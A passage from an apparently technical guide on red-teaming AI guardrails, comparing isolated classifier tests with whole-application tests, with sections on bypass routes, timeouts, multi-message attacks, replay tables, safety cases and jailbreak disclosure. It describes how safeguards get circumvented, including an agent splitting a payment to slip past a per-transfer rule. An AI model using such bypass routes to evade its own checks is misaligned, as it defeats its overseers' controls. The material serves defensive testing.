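Single-message tests of the application have the same weakness. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a safety instruction in the model's prompt instead of a separate classifier. For every model tested, attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than single-message attacks. Against Claude, multi-message attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time with the safety instruction, while single-message attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time without it. These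 figures don't measure any guardrail's miss rate, because the tests didn't include a classifier. But they suggest that testing through the application's user input can still underestimate how often attacks succeed if the tests use only single messages.

A tester can find out how many earlier messages the application passes to the guardrail only by reading its code or its logs.

### Requests that the guardrail never checks

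A guardrail can't block a request that doesn't reach it. Suppose the pharmacy checks messages from its website, but an old version of its mobile app calls the protected model directly. The guardrail might miss 2% of harmful requests when tested in isolation, but 100% of those sent through the old app would reach the model unchecked. Even if only one user in a hundred still has the old app, an attacker who discovers it can use it for every attempt. Uploaded files, or an internal tool that staff use to summarise emails, might also bypass the guardrail. The requests in images that got past WildGuard are a measured example of this problem.

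The application's owner can look for routes that bypass the guardrail by using a harmless test phrase instead of a disallowed request. The owner configures the guardrail to block a phrase that no customer would write, sends it by every route, and checks the guardrail's log for a block each time. If the log shows a block but the model answers anyway, the application isn't enforcing the guardrail's verdict.

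Timeouts are harder to notice because they affect only some requests. An application that can't get a verdict in time has to either let the request through or refuse it. If it lets requests through, and the guardrail misses a share m of disallowed texts and fails to answer for a share u, then

effective miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

If the guardrail misses 2% of harmful requests and gives no answer for 1% of all requests, and the application lets the unanswered ones through, the effective miss rate is almost 3%, about one and a half times the rate measured in isolation. If the application refuses unanswered requests instead, it turns away 1% of harmless users, ten times the refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers calibrated to. The formula assumes that timeouts are equally likely for all requests, but they may well be more common for long texts, which take longer to classify. Testers can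 measure both effects by making the guardrail slow or unavailable in a copy of the application and checking what users receive.

Tool actions can escape a text filter in a different way. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and the model made two $1,000 transfers, which broke the rule against splitting payments. An output guardrail that reads only the chat would have missed both transfers. One that checks each transfer separately would have allowed both, since each was within the limit. To detect the violation, a guardrail would need the user's request, both transfers and the rule.

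This also limits what an isolated test of a tool-call guardrail can show. A tester can write a list of forbidden calls and measure how many the guardrail blocks, but the list won't contain sequences of calls nobody thought of, and the model's behaviour determines which sequences occur.

### Which isolated results carried over

Isolated miss rates were most useful where the guardrail only allowed or blocked a text and the test used the text that the application would give it. Biswas's experiment meets both conditions. Multiplying each detector's miss rate by the 41% success rate of the larger model without a detector gives an estimate of how many injections would get past the detector and also work:

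| Detector | Miss rate | Estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 68% | 28% | 26% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 56% | 23% | 25% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 95% | 39% | 40% |

The estimates for the smaller model are just as close. They are close because the missed injections were about as effective as the caught ones. Biswas combined saved verdicts with saved replies instead of running a complete application, so routing errors and timeouts could not affect the results.

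Wang, Wang and colleagues ranked twelve configurations of their six guardrails on a combined score for safety, usefulness and speed. The order stayed the same when they switched the protected model, which acted as the planner, from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2.

Miss rates were a poor guide to harm prevented when the model already refused most attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests with Llama 2, which refuses far more than Vicuna. One of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly the same attacks succeeded with it as without it (a correlation of 0.965), because it mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. A text filter blocked only 295 of the same prompts but changed the results much more (a correlation of 0.520), so choosing by miss rate would have favored the less useful of the two. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are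 uncertain.

Thresholds and false alarm rates carried over worst from prompts to documents. At the threshold Biswas chose, the ProtectAI detector blocked 1% of harmless prompts but 40% of harmless documents. A Qwen model that Biswas used as a fourth detector separated harmless documents from those with behaviour-changing injections well (an AUROC of 0.909), but it missed 80.5% of the injections while blocking only 0.1% of the harmless documents. On documents, the threshold was too low for ProtectAI and too high for Qwen, even though both detectors had the same false alarm rate on prompts.

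The robot study found a similar change with a single guardrail. Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the user's instruction and 21.7% when it checked the robot's plan. Its bypass rates in the two positions were 40.0% and 44.4%, so a developer who compared only bypass rates would have seen little reason to prefer either position.

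## How to order a test programme from guardrail to application

A team with permission to test both the guardrail and the application should usually start with the guardrail, where misses are cheap to find, and then send those misses through the application to see which ones do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, puts this kind of testing inside a larger process with five steps:

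1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. These can include guardrails, controls on who gets access, and maintenance that keeps the other safeguards effective.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, preferably with outsiders reviewing the reasoning.

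For the third step, AISI accepts red-team results on all safeguards combined or on individual components, as well as results from fixed test sets and automated attacks. An isolated test of a guardrail therefore counts as evidence, but it can't show on its own that the requirement is met, because the requirement is about what users can do. One of AISI's examples is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model, and a guardrail's miss rate doesn't show whether users can carry out such attacks.

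### The requirement and the production guardrail

The pharmacy might require that its assistant never help anyone buy prescription medicines without a prescription, even if they spend a whole day trying, in English or Polish. How hard the testers have to try depends on how the requirement describes these people. A fixed set of plainly worded prompts may be enough for curious customers, but a reseller who comes back every day calls for an adaptive test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact description: a "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

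Before anyone sees a result, the company should also write down the highest miss rate and false alarm rate it will accept. A team that has just spent a month reducing the miss rate from 20% to 12% will find 12% much more acceptable than it would have at the start.

The testers then need the guardrail as it runs in production, with the same version, threshold, prompt template and preprocessing. To check that they have it, they can send 50 harmless requests through the application and the same 50 to their isolated copy, then compare the scores in the logs. If the scores differ noticeably, the copy is probably missing something, such as a limit on text length. At this stage they can also send the harmless test phrase from the last section by every route. That may take an hour, and it could reveal that the guardrail is switched off before they spend weeks mapping it.

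### A baseline, with EvalHub as an example

Red Hat published a walkthrough in September 2026 of a baseline test with EvalHub, an open-source evaluation platform. The tester points EvalHub at a labelled dataset and specifies which column holds the prompt and which labels mean "block" or "allow". Red Hat ran two guardrails on the same set of prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. One looked for fixed text patterns, and the other was a small trained classifier called DeBERTa:

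| | Pattern matching | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Miss rate | 83.5% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% of checks | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |

Red Hat calls the pattern matcher only marginally better than a coin flip. Its figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were disallowed, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have beaten the pattern matcher by scoring 57%. Red Hat also describes the classifier as about three times slower, which is true of the median. Among the slowest checks, which cause the delays that users notice, it is about fourteen times slower.

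Red Hat has a commercial interest here, since the series ends with instructions for deploying guardrails on its own product, OpenShift AI. The walkthrough is still a good model for a baseline because it reports both kinds of error and the delay, and anyone can rerun it. The ranking may not hold for another company's traffic, because the prompts came from public datasets, which the classifier's developers may have used for training. One of the two built-in benchmarks covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the other covers toxicity and profanity, so the pharmacy would have to supply its own prompts about prescriptions.

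After measuring the guardrail's baseline, the testers use a grid of matched prompts to find which kinds of disallowed prompts it misses. A second person confirms that each missed prompt is disallowed, and the testers then try the confirmed misses on the application.

### Replaying misses and catches

The testers replay every confirmed miss through the application, along with a sample of the disallowed prompts that the guardrail caught. Each replayed case falls into one of four groups:

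| | Application stays safe | Application does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail missed the text in isolation | Another part stopped the attempt. Put the miss on the guardrail's repair list, and replay it when the protected model changes. | Repair this first. Restrict the affected feature if the repair will take long. |
| Guardrail caught the text in isolation | Check the log to confirm that the guardrail blocked it. If so, do nothing. | Look for faulty wiring. Retraining the guardrail won't help. |

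A safe result for a caught prompt needs the log check because the protected model may have refused after the application ignored the guardrail.

The bottom right cell is easy to overlook because replaying prompts that the guardrail already catches seems pointless. If one still gets through the application, the application's log usually narrows down the cause. If the log has no verdict, the guardrail never ran. If the verdict differs from the one in the isolated test, the guardrail received different text or has different settings. If the verdict is right, the application did not act on it or acted too late.

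Documented settings can cause this kind of failure without any bug. One of OpenAI's software kits for building agents runs output guardrails only on the last agent in a workflow, so harmful text from an earlier agent could pass unchecked to the next one. Developers can also save time by running an input guardrail in parallel with the agent, but the agent might then cancel a customer's order before the guardrail finishes its check. OpenAI recommends making the agent wait when the cost or risk of starting it is too high.

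Suppose the pharmacy's guardrail misses 150 of 1,000 disallowed prompts. The testers replay all 150 misses and a random 100 of the 850 catches. With invented results:

| | Replayed | Safe | Harmful | Estimated harmful cases in the full 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 150 | 132 | 18 | 18 |
| Caught | 100 | 98 | 2 | 17 |

The two harmful catches represent about 17 in the full set, so wiring faults cause nearly half of the estimated harm. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 2 to 60 for the 17, but replaying only the misses would have given an attack success rate of 1.8% instead of about 3.5%. Pooling the replays would give 20 out of 250, or 8%, which is far too high because misses are over-represented among them.

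Wiring faults tend to affect a whole route into the application, so testers should sample catches from every route and weight the results by each route's traffic. If both harmful catches arrived as uploaded files, testers can start by checking the upload route.

One safe replay of a miss is weak evidence that the model will respond safely every time. If the model complies with a prompt 10% of the time, five replays will all be safe about 59% of the time. It takes 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Testers can start with five replays of every miss and save the longer runs for misses that would do serious harm.

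They should replay some harmless prompts too, because the application may refuse requests that the guardrail allows.

### Fixes, regression tests and reruns

It makes sense to fix routing faults first, because a single one can let through everything the guardrail catches. Harmful misses come next, followed by misses that another part of the application stopped. After each fix, testers rerun the isolated grid, then replay the affected cases.

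Every confirmed miss becomes a regression test, a prompt that later versions of the guardrail must catch. A closely matched prompt that the guardrail should allow is added to the test set with it.

Developers shouldn't see all the misses. Suppose the testers find 60 in one blind spot, give 40 to the developers and hold back 20 written by different people. If the retrained guardrail catches 39 of the 40 but only 8 of the 20, it has mostly learned the specific examples. The held-back set becomes less informative with reuse, so the testers have to add new prompts from time to time. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues takes a similar precaution by not training on the red team's queries, except through the routine patching that would also happen in production.

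Prompts that the current guardrail missed are a poor basis for choosing a new guardrail. The current guardrail scores zero on them by definition, so almost any rival would look better. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without regard to how any guardrail classified them.

Different changes call for different reruns:

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Guardrail version | The whole isolated set, then the replays |
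| Threshold | Recalculate both error rates from saved scores, then replay the prompts whose verdict changed |
| Protected model | Replay all known misses. An output guardrail also needs a new set of replies from the new model |
| Policy | Relabel the prompts, then recalculate the error rates. Rerun everything if the guardrail reads the policy |
| Code joining the parts | Caught prompts by every route |

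A hosted guardrail is worth testing every week with a small set of prompts, in case the vendor has updated it. AISI's fourth step also requires regular reassessment because new jailbreaks appear after deployment. Rerunning old prompts won't reveal those, so each reassessment needs some new attacks.

### How a safety case turns results into a decision

AISI's fifth step, deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, is the hardest to quantify. One method is a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

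Clymer and colleagues' example concerns an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person gets over time. Time matters because people who would need months to get past the safeguards may give up.

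An "uplift model" converts those times into risk. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the novice's chances of success without and with the safeguards. The novice makes the same progress as before, only later. The yearly risk is

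R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from each success, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. (The published formula for that baseline uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

For example, suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year, and that each has a 10% chance of success after getting answers to 60 requests. Fewer answers give them no chance, and more don't improve it. At two requests a day, getting 60 answers takes 30 days without safeguards. If 40 of the 100 people would persist that long, about four succeed each year. If getting past the safeguards adds 45 days and only five people would persist for the full 75 days, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5 a year.

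The developer then follows three policies. It doesn't deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above T, it keeps testing after deployment, and it corrects any rising risk within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In the researchers' simulation, the risk took three months to reach T after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. But they chose the one-month limit arbitrarily and concede that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

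The example supports testing parts separately, but it doesn't isolate the guardrail. The researchers test account bans separately and convert each ban into extra time for the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical. The main test still covers the input and output classifiers together with the model's trained refusals.

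A guardrail's miss rate is therefore not an input to these formulas, but it can still improve the estimate indirectly. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would. A red team that starts with the map of blind spots should need less time than most outsiders, which makes the risk estimate more cautious.

A pharmacy probably doesn't need an uplift model. It can compare its replay results with the limits it wrote down at the start.

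### The case for starting with the application

The obvious objection to testing the guardrail first is that people use the whole application, which can fail because of how its parts interact. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 62,808 observations of six models in four deployment configurations. The configuration that split each task into pieces and combined the results produced about one extra safety failure for every 14 cases. The study measured models rather than guardrails, but a guardrail that reads the pieces separately could plausibly do worse too.

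*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also argues that guardrails check individual inputs, outputs or sequences of actions and can't detect failures that develop across several stages. A real case supports this. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government team CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The team's attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and succeeded in about half of its attempts. Testers would not have found this attack by only sending disallowed prompts to a guardrail.

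These are good reasons to test the application, but they don't show that it should be tested first. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) proposes that testers use the least expensive method that gives the evidence they need for each layer. One call to the guardrail is enough to find a miss, while an attack that combines several parts needs the whole application. Finding the misses first also leaves more application runs for such attacks. A team with 10,000 application runs could use them to send 10,000 untried prompts once each. If it tests those prompts on the guardrail first and finds 300 misses, it can replay each miss 29 times in the application and still have 1,300 runs left for multi-stage attacks and prompts the guardrail caught.

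Knowledge of the guardrail can also make application tests more productive. In AISI's work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, also covered in Burges Salmon's summary, testers had a version of the model without refusals and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led to fixes in the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. According to the summary, this kind of access, including live signals from the classifiers, helped testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

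### When the guardrail is the wrong place to start

Testers can't test the guardrail first if it has no separate endpoint. Some hosted chat services have filters that customers can't call directly, so customers can only test the application. If the response has a field that identifies which part blocked a request, they can still learn some of what separate tests would have shown.

A guardrail that uses the protected model's activations (its internal features) is also hard to isolate. The model has to process each text before the guardrail can classify it, so the test takes more compute than an ordinary guardrail call, and saved activations are of little use once the model changes. The model's developer can still test such a guardrail on its own, but most of the developer's customers can't.

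Some harm occurs only through a model's actions. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites earlier research as evidence that a model's refusals in text are a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. Wang and colleagues needed a simulated home to find out whether their household robot did harm, because a list of labelled instructions could not have shown this. For an agent that moves money or deletes files, testers should start with a sandboxed copy of the application, where its actions have no real effects.

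A team with time for only one test should test the application, because that result bears directly on whether to release it. If the log includes the guardrail's verdicts, this single run can also give a small version of the replay table.

### Reports and disclosure to the supplier

A test report should start with the requirement and the people it has to hold against. It should then give the date, the exact guardrail set-up and the version of the protected model, because the results apply only to that combination. It should report the miss and false alarm rates together, with their intervals and a breakdown by blind spot. The replay table should state how many times the testers replayed each case and how they sampled the cases the guardrail caught.

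*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* adds a useful check on whether an outsider could later determine from the records which policy fired, whether the guardrail ran, and who was responsible for the decision. AISI offers developers a template for recording safeguard evaluations.

Before reporting a miss to the guardrail's supplier, the company should rerun it with the supplier's recommended settings. If the guardrail then catches the text, the company's own threshold or preprocessing caused the miss. The pharmacy's long Polish letters might be such a case.

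Finding somewhere to report a vulnerability can be difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 vendors had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper has a personal grievance, since SpaceXAI sent him only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak in 2025. It isn't clear whether these exclusions also cover guardrails that developers download separately, such as Meta's Llama Guard, so the company should ask before sending a report.

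A company should also read a bounty's terms before reporting a miss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks both require confidentiality agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose system has the same weakness. A company that uses guardrails from two suppliers could therefore be unable to tell one about a miss it has already reported to the other.

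A report of a guardrail's miss has to let the supplier reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name. A guardrail report should also include the threshold, the policy text, and the verdict and score for each example. Testers must not attach child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime to hold or send even in a safety report. Only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this.

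Longpre and colleagues' tool, FLARE-AI, produces a standard report that the sender can direct to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordinators tag reports so that, for example, Meta could subscribe to all reports about Llama 3.3. Tags for guardrail versions would also help, because many products use the same few guardrails.

A supplier can't easily tell how serious a miss is, because it doesn't know what the customer's application does. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists this among the questions that AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre consider unresolved. The customer can help by sending its replay results with the missed examples. A result such as "18 of 150 misses led to harm" helps the supplier judge severity better than the 150 examples alone,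 and it reveals little about the application.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a limited embargo, after which the finder may describe the problem publicly in general terms. When the supplier releases a fix, the company should run its regression tests and held-back prompts on the new version before switching to it.
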